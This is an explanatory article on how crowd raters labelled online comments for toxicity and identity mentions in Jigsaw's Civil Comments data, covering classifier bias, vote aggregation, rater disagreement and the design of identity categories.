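# Crowd-rater labelling of toxicity and identity in online comments: identity coverage, rater accuracy and sample size

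## What toxicity and identity labels are, and what they are for

A toxicity label records whether people judged an online comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make others leave the discussion. The definition is from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds tools against online abuse. An identity label records whether the comment mentions a group such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Crowd raters, who are paid per task through online platforms, supply both labels. Developers use the toxicity labels to train software that scores new comments, and the identity labels to check whether the software does worse on comments about some groups than about others.

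Software of this kind is called a toxicity classifier. Jigsaw's classifier is Perspective API. A website sends it a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1. Publishers wanted it because it let them moderate large numbers of comments. Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, reported that it allowed the New York Times to expand the scope of its reader comments tenfold. Jigsaw lists other tools built on it, including one that gives writers feedback as they type and a browser extension that lets readers choose how much toxicity they see.

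Nobody can write a rule that reliably identifies rude comments, so a classifier has to learn from examples. For its largest public data set, Jigsaw showed each comment to between 3 and 10 raters, and a few comments to far more, as VentureBeat reported. The label is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, so it is 0.7 if 7 out of 10 did. A classifier trained on many such labels should in principle predict how likely a reader is to find a new comment toxic. However, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a data set that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten readers would object. They also doubt the definition's premise that toxic comments drive people away, because in one experiment they cite, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed the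 toxic posts.

### Why a second layer of labels

Jigsaw's early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that named certain groups. The standard account is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw. They had trained their model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Their example of the problem was "I am a gay man". Roberts cites a test by the technology site Engadget in which "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. In Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council, a conference organiser, an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today scored 0.82.

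The cause was the mix of comments in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, roughly 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A model that predicted toxicity from the word alone would then be right more often than not on those comments.

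Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page on the episode, makes the broader claim that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic, and that the raters had labelled them correctly. Correct labelling means that better raters would not have prevented the failure. But "most" looks overstated, at least for the Wikipedia data, where the same arithmetic gives a toxic share of about 19% for comments with "muslim" and 11% for those with "black", against a base rate of 9.6%.

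Dixon and colleagues tested their diagnosis by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to restore the normal balance for the affected words. The differences in false-positive rates between identity terms shrank by 29%. When they added the same number of random passages instead, the differences grew slightly, so the extra data alone did not explain the improvement.

Overall accuracy on the general test set would not have revealed the problem. The set held 31,866 comments, and if "gay" was as common there as in the training data, about 160 of them contained it. A model could misclassify all of those and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. To find the fault, someone has to identify the comments about gay people and measure the model's performance on them separately.

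Dixon and colleagues call such a difference in performance unintended bias, and they distinguish it from unfairness, which depends on how a website uses the scores. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, it becomes harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word appear sooner and other comments appear later. If the site publishes comments in batches, the bias may not affect commenters.

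They first made comments with known identities by slotting identity words into templates, such as "I am a" followed by the word. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Templates give clean comparisons, but people rarely write like that, and a word list misses mentions of a group that use other words. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore asked crowd raters to read real comments and mark the groups they mentioned. A rater can recognise that "people who do not believe in any god" refers to atheists. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective on both the templates and the real comments. The real comments revealed more bias and more variation between groups, although broadly the same groups had the worst results.

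### Whose identity

An identity label describes the identities mentioned in a comment, not those of the people who wrote or rated it. For example, a comment complaining that the writer's gay neighbour plays the trumpet at midnight gets the label "homosexual, gay or lesbian", whatever the sexual orientation of the writer or of the raters who judged whether the comment was toxic.

Dixon and colleagues defined bias by a text's content because developers usually have no demographic information on authors or readers. This definition still captures some harm to authors, because people describe themselves in what they write. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German. Texts containing "as a Black person" or "as a gay" were much more likely to count as toxic than equivalent texts with other adjectives. "As a French man, I agree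 with the previous comment" had a toxicity score of only 3%.

Identity labels of Jigsaw's sort cannot expose bias that depends on who wrote a comment. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English. A comment in that dialect about road repairs names no group, so it carries no identity label, and a test built on identity mentions counts it in the background, meaning all the comments that do not mention the group under test.

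Raters' own identities can also change the toxicity labels they give. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues studied this by forming specialised rater pools, recruited by how raters describe themselves and including African American and LGBTQ raters. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw did not document the demographics of its raters, so Perspective's users had no such information about them.

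### Civil Comments

The main public data set with both toxicity and identity labels is Civil Comments. It is named after a commenting plugin for independent news sites, which shut down in 2017 and left its public comments as an open archive. The comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language news sites around the world, according to the data catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The archive contains no user ids. Jigsaw paid for the labels and released the labelled data for a public competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests.

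The full set has 1,999,514 comments, with 1,804,874 for training and 97,320 each for validation and testing. All have toxicity labels, but only 448,000 went to identity raters. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* reproduces the first training record, which four raters judged for toxicity and none for identity. Its identity columns are empty because nobody checked the comment for identity, so a user who reads empty columns as "mentions no group" will put unexamined comments into the background.

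Jigsaw later published the individual answers behind the training part, which is unusual and makes much of the later research on these raters possible. *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters* (Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) reports 15,855,266 toxicity ratings by 8,899 raters, and 2,597,365 identity ratings of 405,159 comments by 4,592 raters. That is about 8.8 toxicity ratings and 6.4 identity ratings per comment. The average toxicity rater judged almost 1,800 comments, so one person's habits can affect many labels.

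Sources disagree on how many comments have identity labels, mostly because they count different things.

| Comments with identity labels | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 250,000 | the first release, for the competition | VentureBeat |
| 405,130 | the training part | TensorFlow |
| 405,159 | the training part, counted from the individual ratings | Marchiori Manerba and colleagues |
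| 448,000 | training, validation and test parts together | TensorFlow |
| 450,000 | apparently the same total, rounded | Borkan and colleagues |

Marchiori Manerba and colleagues report that Jigsaw chose about 250,000 comments for identity labelling at random, and about 250,000 more because a model or a word match suggested that they mentioned a group. These rough figures add up to more than the 448,000. The randomly chosen comments are also not necessarily the same ones as in the first release, although the two figures of 250,000 are easy to confuse.

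### The three-way trade-off

Jigsaw's raters could choose among 24 identities across gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Borkan and colleagues say this list is "not comprehensive and does not provide universal coverage". They write that they designed it to balance how many identities it covers, how accurately crowd raters can mark them, and whether each identity has enough examples to give meaningful results.

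Improving one of these can make another worse. In an invented example, a team can pay for 100,000 answers to the question "which religions does this comment mention?". With five raters per comment, it can label 20,000 comments. If 2% of them mention Muslims, it gets 400 examples.

If the team doubles the raters from five to ten per comment to make the labels more reliable, it can afford only 10,000 comments instead of 20,000, and the number that mention Muslims falls from 400 to 200. If it cuts the raters to two to get more examples, it can label 50,000 comments, including 1,000 that mention Muslims, but there is no third rater to break a tie when the two disagree. For finer coverage, the team could replace "Muslim" with "Sunni", "Shia" and "Muslim, unspecified". This would split the original 400 comments into three categories, two of which would probably be tiny, and raters who know little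 about Islam would start to guess. Merging all religions into one label would reduce rater mistakes and provide more examples for that label, but the team could no longer use it to tell whether a classifier treats comments about Muslims worse than comments about Christians.

A bigger budget eases these limits but doesn't remove them, because news comments rarely mention some groups. In the 1.8 million training comments, Borkan and colleagues count 53,429 that mention women, 2,499 that mention transgender people and 1,291 that mention heterosexual people.

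The shortage gets worse when later users take a sample. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) draws 200,000 comments from the set and keeps 20,000 for testing. That leaves 247 test comments in the Muslim group, 146 in the Black group and 83 in the Jewish group. The Hindu and atheist groups fall below the cut-off of 50 and are left out of the reported results, even though Jigsaw paid raters to look for both. The other 18,217 test comments form the background. Jigsaw sent fewer than a quarter of the comments to identity raters, so many of those 18,217 were probably never checked for identity, and some will mention the groups that are short of examples.

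### The end of Perspective API

Perspective, the classifier that this labelling served, will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved and fewer people now need a standalone tool for this purpose.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its uses went well beyond comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, of which 29 used it to filter training text for language models and 61 used it to evaluate language models. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets, so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with it. They also ask Jigsaw to release the model versions and the guidelines for raters.

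The labelled comments are still available, and researchers still use them. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (November 2026) uses the 24 identity labels to group comments when testing a classifier. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026), a study of language models as labellers, calculates the number of toxic votes for each comment from its fractional label and number of raters. The labels are also used to train other classifiers, such as Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative to Perspective. Detoxify is trained on the data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle competitions, including Civil Comments, so it adopts Jigsaw's idea of what toxicity is.

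## How raters score a comment for toxicity

According to TensorFlow, the Civil Comments raters could not see the comment that a reply was answering. If someone had written "Only an idiot pays £9 to park and then writes in to complain" under a news article about parking charges, the raters would have had to decide from the text alone whether the writer was attacking a stranger or teasing a friend.

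Goyal and colleagues published the full form they gave raters in 2022. The form uses the same template as Jigsaw's earlier work and starts with a checkbox for comments that are in a foreign language or otherwise incomprehensible. The examples of incomprehensible text are gibberish and "different dialect", so a rater might tick the same box for a comment in African-American English as for a string of random letters.

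Next come four questions about particular kinds of bad behaviour, which raters answer with "yes", "no" or "not sure":

- Does the comment contain swear words or other obscene language?
- Is it insulting, inflammatory or negative towards a person or group?
- Does it threaten anyone, or encourage violence or harm, including self-harm?
- Is it a hateful or discriminatory comment against a group, based on something like race, religion, gender, disability or age?

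Most raters would probably answer "yes" to the insult question for the parking comment and "no" to the other questions. The insult question is the only one with an instruction to lean towards "yes" or "not sure" when in doubt. Civil Comments also has a label for sexually explicit content, which the 2022 form leaves out.

The overall toxicity question comes last, with four possible answers.

| Answer | When raters should choose it |
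|---|---|
| Very toxic | The comment is very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, or for some other reason very likely to make a user leave or stop giving their view |
| Toxic | It is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or for some other reason somewhat likely to have that effect |
| Hard to say ("I'm not sure" in 2022) | It could be toxic in some contexts |
| Not toxic | It is neutral, civil or even nice, and very unlikely to put people off |

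The form doesn't link the subtypes to the overall answer, so a rater can call the parking comment an insult and still choose "not toxic". Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw defines each of Perspective's attributes in one sentence and never explains how they relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete. The subtype labels also seem less reliable than the toxicity label. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), even participants who agreed that a comment was toxic disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

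### From ten answers to one label

Ten people rate the parking comment. One chooses "very toxic", four "toxic", two "hard to say" and three "not toxic". The fractional label is the share of raters who chose "very toxic" or "toxic", which here is 5/10, or 0.5. Each "hard to say" answer affects the label in the same way as a "not toxic" answer.

To get a yes-or-no label, researchers usually call a comment toxic if the fraction is at least 0.5. The parking comment barely meets this threshold. Borkan and colleagues count about 8% of the comments in the training data as toxic.

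Goyal and colleagues combined the same four answers differently. They scored "very toxic" as −2, "toxic" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "not toxic" as 1, and treated a comment as toxic if its average score was below zero. The table shows the results of both rules for five invented comments with ten raters each.

| Comment | Very toxic | Toxic | Hard to say | Not toxic | Fraction | Label at 0.5 | Average score |
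|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parking comment | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | toxic | −0.3 |
| A violent insult | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | toxic | −1.8 |
| Mild rudeness that everyone notices | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | toxic | −1.0 |
| A coded slur that four raters recognise | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 | not toxic | −0.2 |
| A thank-you note | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 | not toxic | 1.0 |

The cut-off puts the parking comment in the same class as the violent insult. A classifier trained on the binary labels cannot learn that half the raters saw nothing clearly wrong with the parking comment, while none found the insult acceptable. The cut-off also puts the coded slur in the same class as the thank-you note, although four in ten raters found the slur very toxic. The slur would be labelled toxic if the label were based on the average score.

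Keeping the fraction avoids some of this, but the fraction measures agreement rather than severity, so the violent insult and the mild rudeness both get 1.0. Civil Comments has a separate severe-toxicity label, which presumably records the share of "very toxic" answers, since the form has no other question about severity. That label would be 0.8 for the violent insult and 0 for the mild rudeness.

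The cut-off hides a lot of disagreement among raters in the real data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* matched non-toxic comments to their raters' subtype answers and found that about a quarter had at least one vote for toxicity or for a subtype such as insult.

### Most comments have four raters

Comments in this data set usually have at most ten raters, though VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that up to thousands of people saw some comments because of Jigsaw's sampling and its efforts to improve accuracy. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, 66% of comments have exactly four raters.

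With four raters, the fraction of toxic votes can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a tie counts as toxic. Suppose 40% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic. The chance that at least two out of four do so is 52% (1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³), so the comment is more likely than not to get a label that most raters would reject. With ten raters, the chance of at least five toxic votes is 37%. If the rule required more than half the votes, four raters would label the comment toxic only 18% of the time.

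Noise of this kind can change research findings. *"You" Is Not Toxic* compares replies to toxic comments with replies to other comments. In the same conversations, the replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic themselves when the labels used all the raters, but only 1.63 times as likely when each label came from a single rater.

### "And" or "or"

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the rating instructions join these conditions with "or", so a comment that meets either one counts as toxic. Jigsaw therefore trained Perspective on labels that do not match the definition its users read.

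The parking comment is toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition, because calling people idiots is rude but seems unlikely to make many readers leave a discussion of parking charges. A polite 2,000-word comment about loft insulation might well make readers leave, but it isn't rude, so it would be toxic only under a literal reading of the instructions.

Hartmann and colleagues seem to be right in practice, and the labels probably contain more toxic comments than the public definition would allow. The 2022 form describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave. On a more charitable reading, "otherwise" could mean that rudeness is itself one of the things that make people leave, in which case the form and the public definition roughly agree. But a rater who has decided that a comment is rude has no reason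 to ask whether anyone would leave. Measuring how many more comments are labelled toxic as a result would require a set of comments rated under both wordings.

The wording also varies on who would leave. Jigsaw's Vasserman, in the slides *Conversation—AI*, gives the question as whether the comment would "make you leave a discussion". The public definition refers to "people" and the 2022 form to "a user". A rater who is hard to offend might stay in a discussion that they expect most others to leave, and would then answer "no" to the question about "you" and "yes" to the one about "people".

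### Showing the parent comment

A rater who sees the reply "Well, aren't you clever" without the post it answers has to guess whether it is sincere, or choose "hard to say". It is a compliment if the poster has just mended their own boiler, but probably sarcasm if they have misread the article.

Researchers later had raters judge about 10,000 Civil Comments replies with the parent comment shown. *"You" Is Not Toxic* reports that these raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. However, part of the drop may come from who the new raters were or how many of them judged each reply.

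Context can make raters more lenient or stricter. In controlled experiments reported in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had context. Both effects are plausible, because a parent comment can show that an apparent insult is harmless or reveal a hidden one. The overall effect will depend on the comments and the raters, so a fixed correction for labels made without context is unlikely to work.

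Raters also need more time when they have to read a comment's context. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages rate just under 3,000 Reddit comments inside their threads. They cut each discussion into chains of replies, ideally five comments long, because they thought it impractical to make raters read dozens. The raters still disagreed, in many cases because they had different but defensible readings of the same comment.

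One argument for hiding the parent comment from raters is that Perspective was never given it either. If raters call a reply toxic because of what came before it, a classifier that gets only the reply cannot learn why. Hartmann and colleagues would answer that this is a fault in the classifier, since the meaning of a sentence depends on who says it to whom. A developer whose classifier reads whole threads should show raters whole threads too.

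### Asking about covert offence

The coded slur in the table falls below the 0.5 cut-off because most raters don't recognise it. Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, designed a task to catch such comments. They took about 50,000 comments with low Perspective scores from the identity-labelled part of Civil Comments. At least one rater, but no more than 40% of raters, had called each comment toxic, and at least one had called it an attack on an identity.

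The new raters labelled each comment as explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive, not offensive or "not sure". If they chose implicitly offensive, they also picked a type, such as sarcasm, a microaggression (a subtle slight against a group) or an insult disguised by misspelling.

Before judging a comment, raters answered two warm-up questions. One was whether they could think of a community that might find the text derogatory even if the text did not name that community. In an early version without these questions, raters misjudged the openly offensive comment "Peter is an idiot" 43% of the time. With the questions, the error rate fell to 5%. Raters still missed many stereotypes and veiled threats, so Nario and colleagues added a table of examples to the instructions.

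In the final data, 38% of the ratings were "covertly offensive" and 11% "overtly offensive", so almost half found offence in comments that the original scheme would mostly label non-toxic. The researchers had picked comments that were already suspicious, so this share doesn't estimate how much offence the original raters missed across Civil Comments. The warm-up question also invites raters to look for someone who might object, which will lead them to find more offence.

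The resulting labels were hard to learn from. A classifier trained on them ranked a covertly offensive comment above another comment only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TensorFlow's catalogue has carried a warning since June 2022 about a possible data-quality problem in this subset. Nario and colleagues explain that Jigsaw had settled on "toxicity" because raters agreed on it more easily than on other terms. Asking raters about covert offence seems to catch comments that the simpler question misses, but with less agreement.

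### Grading instead of voting

Another way to preserve the difference between a mild insult and a violent one is to ask raters several graded questions and combine the answers with a statistical model. Kennedy and colleagues did this for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (2020). These models, which come from educational testing, treat a comment a bit like a pupil and the questions like exam questions of varying difficulty, and they allow for strict and lenient raters.

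In the simplest version, with yes-or-no answers, each comment has a level of hatefulness, each question has a difficulty, and each rater has a degree of reluctance to say "yes". The model is:

log-odds of "yes" = comment's level − question's difficulty − rater's reluctance

For example, suppose a comment has level 1 and the question "is this insulting?" has difficulty 0. A rater with reluctance 0 has log-odds of 1 of saying "yes", which is a probability of 73%. A rater with reluctance 1 says "yes" half the time. If the question is "does this call for violence?", with difficulty 3, the first rater's probability drops to 12%. Graded answers add a term for each step up the scale.

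Fitting the model finds the levels, difficulties and reluctances that best explain all the answers together. A simple vote would give a comment a lower score if it happened to get three reluctant raters, but the model corrects for their reluctance. It also places comments on a continuous scale, so it can separate two comments that would both get a fraction of 1.0.

The model makes the strong assumptions that all the questions measure one underlying quantity and that a rater's reluctance is the same for every comment. Someone who is relaxed about insults to politicians but strict about insults to Muslims doesn't fit the second assumption. The model averages the two attitudes, but the difference between them may be what researchers studying identity need to know.

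Ranking comments is simpler than scoring each one separately. Jigsaw later ran a competition on the severity of toxic comments and pointed entrants to Ruddit, a data set of Reddit comments by Hada and colleagues. Ruddit's raters saw four comments at a time and picked the most and least offensive. Those two choices determine five of the six possible comparisons between the four comments. But a ranking has no zero point, so raters must pick a most offensive comment even when all four are harmless.

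### What a correct answer would be

None of these tasks determines whether a rater can be wrong. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which raters give their own view, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they apply someone else's rule. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) uses this distinction in its survey of 135 hate speech data sets.

A prescriptive rule might be "mark as toxic any comment that calls a person or group stupid". Under this rule, the parking comment is toxic, and a rater who finds it funny and marks it "not toxic" has made a mistake. Accuracy is the share of answers that apply the rule correctly, so raters can all agree and still be wrong. The person who wrote the rule can supply the reference answers.

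Under a descriptive guideline such as "would this comment make you leave?", a rater who finds the comment amusing is right to say "no". Raters can still misread a comment or click the wrong button, but disagreeing with the majority is not an error. Accuracy then mainly means how close the fraction of raters who say "yes" comes to the share of some population who would say "yes". That depends on how many raters there are and who they are. If half the population would say "yes", the fraction has a standard error of 0.25 with four randomly chosen raters and 0.16 with ten.

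Raters who judge whether "people" would leave are predicting what others will do, so this question fits neither description very well. In principle, a website could check the prediction by counting who stops posting. A rater could report an honest opinion, follow every instruction and still be wrong.

Jigsaw's scheme mixes descriptive and prescriptive approaches. The question in Vasserman's slides is descriptive because it is about "you", while the 2022 form is prescriptive because it has set definitions and worked examples. Goyal and colleagues also screened raters with questions that had correct answers, but they left out ambiguous comments about the groups in their study to avoid dictating what raters should think of them. That seems a sensible compromise, though it means we can learn little about the contested comments from "rater accuracy" on the screening questions.

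To improve a data set, a designer has to know why raters disagree. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists four causes: differences between raters, problems with the comment itself, unclear instructions, and randomness. Better instructions should help under both prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. Differences between raters are a nuisance only under a prescriptive guideline, because a descriptive one is meant to measure them. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings for 1,983 posts from an earlier Jigsaw competition. They judged from a manual analysis that five ratings per post were enough to capture meaningful disagreement and help distinguish it from mistakes.

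### How data sets settle disagreements

Most of the data sets that Wang and colleagues surveyed reduce several answers to a single label. A simple majority vote is the most common method.

| Method | Data sets, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 48 |
| Extra raters from outside the original group | 27 |
| Throwing out items with disagreement | 9 |
| Meetings to discuss the disagreements | 8 |

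A few others label a comment toxic or hateful when raters tie, as the 0.5 cut-off does for Civil Comments, or use another threshold.

Wang and colleagues argue that a majority vote makes sense only if a true answer exists and the majority tends to find it. Those assumptions are reasonable under a prescriptive guideline, although they think discussion would resolve disagreements better than voting. Under a descriptive guideline, a majority vote discards the variety of opinion that the researchers wanted to collect.

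Throwing out disputed items is harder to defend. It would remove the parking comment and the coded slur but keep the violent insult and the thank-you note. A classifier would probably score very well on the remaining comments because they are the easy ones. Much of the data could also be lost. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 85% of comments drew some disagreement, although that figure includes answers to a question about whether participants would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform.

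## Choosing which identities raters can mark

The identity raters for Civil Comments answered five questions about each comment, one for each identity category. Borkan and colleagues give the gender question as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and word the race or ethnicity question the same way. The other three probably had the same form. Raters could tick more than one option per question.

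| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | male; female; transgender; other gender |
| Sexual orientation | heterosexual; homosexual, gay or lesbian; bisexual; other sexual orientation |
| Religion | Christian; Jewish; Muslim; Hindu; Buddhist; atheist; other religion |
| Race or ethnicity | Black; white; Asian; Latino; other race or ethnicity |
| Disability | physical; intellectual or learning; psychiatric or mental illness; other disability |

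These options make 24 labels. Borkan and colleagues' paper lists only 23, leaving out "Asian". This is almost certainly a mistake, since TensorFlow shows an "asian" column in the released data and the paper reports results for comments about Asian people. Anyone who copies the printed list might wrongly assume that these comments are under "other race or ethnicity".

### Broad or fine options

One comment in the data tells the "LGBT community" to stand strong. Kaggle's description of the data, reposted in Tencent Cloud's *Kaggle*, lists the comment's identity labels as 0.8 for homosexual, 0.6 for bisexual and 0.3 for transgender. With a cut-off of 0.5, the comment counts as mentioning gay and bisexual people but not transgender people, even though the abbreviation covers all three groups. "Transgender" was an option under gender, so some raters may have ticked only the boxes for sexual orientation.

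A single "LGBT" option would have avoided this, but it would have hidden large differences between the groups. Borkan and colleagues tested the first version of Perspective on template sentences. They measured how often a toxic sentence without a given identity word scored higher than a harmless sentence with it. The rate should be close to 100% for a good classifier. It was 93% for "transgender" but only 43% for "homosexual", below the 50% expected from guessing.

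Narrow identity options can also cause a mention to go unrecorded. Suppose five raters read a comment about Mexicans. Two tick "Latino", two tick "other race or ethnicity", and one ticks nothing because "Mexican" is a nationality. Each label gets a fraction of 0.4, so neither reaches a cut-off of 0.5, although four of the five raters saw an ethnic group. A researcher who has only the fractions can't safely add them, because the same two raters might have ticked both boxes. Counting the raters who ticked at least one box requires their individual answers.

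Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, went further and divided ethnicity into nine labels. Their data set, TRuST, merges five earlier collections, and student raters labelled 11,498 of its texts with the group each was aimed at.

| Ethnicity label in TRuST | Texts labelled by students | Of which in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 723 | 64 |
| White | 278 | 21 |
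| Asian, except Chinese | 272 | 23 |
| Native American | 169 | 16 |
| Chinese | 157 | 8 |
| Other ethnicity | 129 | 11 |
| Mexican | 114 | 9 |
| Arab | 105 | 7 |
| Latino, except Mexican | 103 | 11 |
| All ethnicity labels | 2,050 | 170 |

One misclassified test comment changes a classifier's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for ethnicity as a whole, but by 14 points for Arabs. Narrower labels also make the rater's decision harder. A rater could mark a complaint about Syrian immigrants as "Arab", as "Middle East", which is a separate label outside ethnicity, or as "refugee", which the instructions extend to immigrants.

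The students still agreed fairly well on the target. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the target and 0.56 for whether the text was toxic. But they had received three rounds of training, which crowd raters rarely get.

### "Other" boxes and free text

A rater who reads a comment about Sikhs can tick "other religion" in Civil Comments. Without that box, the rater would have to choose the wrong religion or leave the question blank, which would put the comment in the background. But the label mixes Sikhs with Jains, Rastafarians and everyone else missing from the list, so a good result for "other religion" doesn't mean that a classifier works well on comments about Sikhs. Such mixtures may also be hard to learn. Atil and colleagues found that language models were poor at identifying "other country" and "other gender", and suggested that the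 variety within these labels was the cause.

An "other" box is still useful to later researchers, because someone who wants a "Sikh" label can search just the comments marked "other religion" instead of the whole data set. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), raters choose from a short list of often-attacked groups or "other", and they also record the words that the post uses for the group, which makes this search easier.

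*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) combines free text with a closed list. Raters highlight the target in the post, or name it if the post only implies it, and then choose one of seven types of group. The free text can catch groups that the designers did not think of. *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (2021) points out that a fixed list contains only targets known when someone wrote it. A list written for comments from 2015 to 2017, for example, would not have included people who refuse Covid vaccines.

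Free text leaves more work for the researcher, who has to decide whether "Hispanics", "Latinx people" and "people from Latin America" are one group or three. It also doesn't remind raters which groups to consider. Without a list of disabilities to look at, a rater may think only of race and religion and miss that "he's off his meds again" refers to mental illness. For crowd raters, a closed list with an "other" box that asks for the group's name seems a good compromise, since most raters would never need to type anything.

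*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that several data sets instead leave the list of groups open in their definitions, with wording like "groups such as". A rater can then call an attack on an unlisted group hateful, but without a label for that group, nobody can count those comments or test a classifier on them.

### More questions, and more than one identity

Five questions take longer to answer than one, and raters will usually answer "none" to all five for a comment about parking charges. A scheme could save time by first asking whether the comment mentions any group, as *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* does. A rater who carelessly answers "no" would then miss every identity in the comment, whereas answering all five questions gives a rater five chances to notice one.

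Separate questions also let raters record combinations, such as both "Black" and "female" for a comment about Black women. Wang and colleagues point out that raters cannot record such identities with mutually exclusive labels. They count 24 data sets that use such labels and 4 that let raters choose several labels from a flat list. TRuST allows only one target per text. Its raters choose the dominant group, or "other" if a text targets several groups equally, so an insult to Black women could be labelled "Black", "woman" or "other".

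Even in Civil Comments, the labels do not show which identities describe the same people. A comment about Black men and white women gets the same four labels as one about white men and Black women. The 24 labels form 276 possible pairs, and a pair cannot appear in more comments than its rarer label does. No pair that includes "transgender" can have more than 2,499 comments in the training data, and most will have far fewer.

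### Raters or word lists

Borkan and colleagues preferred human marking because a word list misses indirect mentions. Their examples include the phrase about not believing in any god and "same-sex marriage", which refers to gay people without using the word "gay". A word list can also wrongly count a black car as a mention of Black people. Borkan and colleagues did not measure how much better human marking was, and left a comparison with simple word matching to future work.

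Word lists can be poor at identifying which group a text targets. In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) extended an existing list of hate terms to cover eleven types of group. In a small check of 33 texts where the list had found a target, the target was correct in 21. The method did especially badly on age and body image, which people often describe without any special vocabulary. Words with innocent meanings are also a problem. The site behind the original list had collected ambiguous terms such as "pancake", which earlier researchers had to remove.

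In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) tried to fix word matching with a larger list and tools for ambiguous words. Their lexicon has 15,123 English terms, compared with 50 in the list that Dixon and colleagues used. About 13,800 of the terms concern race, nationality or ethnicity, about 1,000 concern gender or sexual orientation, and only 355 concern religion. The lexicon does not cover disability.

The terms came from United Nations population tables, a coding scheme for political events, glossaries from two LGBTQ organisations, and Wikipedia's list of names for nationalities. Linguists and software added plurals, common misspellings and combinations with words for people, such as "trans folks". Those combinations make up two-thirds of the lexicon, so it is less varied than its size suggests. Contributors then researched whether each term was an insult and whether it had meanings unrelated to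 identity.

The simplest version of the tool looks up each word of a comment in the lexicon. Other versions also check the grammar, so that "black" counts if it describes a woman but not if it describes a car. Klu and Sethi also trained a small language-processing model to do the same job.

Klu and Sethi compared the results with the human labels in Civil Comments using the F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's marks that are correct with the share of the human marks that it finds. The trained model scored 91.9% and simple matching 91.1%. For race, nationality and ethnicity, one of the grammar checks cut false alarms from 4,079 to 2,764 but raised missed mentions from 32 to 586. Klu and Sethi concluded that simple matching with a good lexicon was the most practical method.

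These scores probably overstate the tool's accuracy. Klu and Sethi accepted only annotations that matched a lexicon entry, so the tool seems not to have been penalised for missing a phrase like "same-sex marriage", which they admit the lexicon lacks. The trained model was also unlikely to learn such phrases, because it was trained only on examples where word matching and the human raters agreed. However, some of the false alarms may have been correct. Klu and Sethi noticed mistakes in the human labels, and a Civil Comments rater has no obvious box to tick for a comment about Canadians, even though it contains a nationality term.

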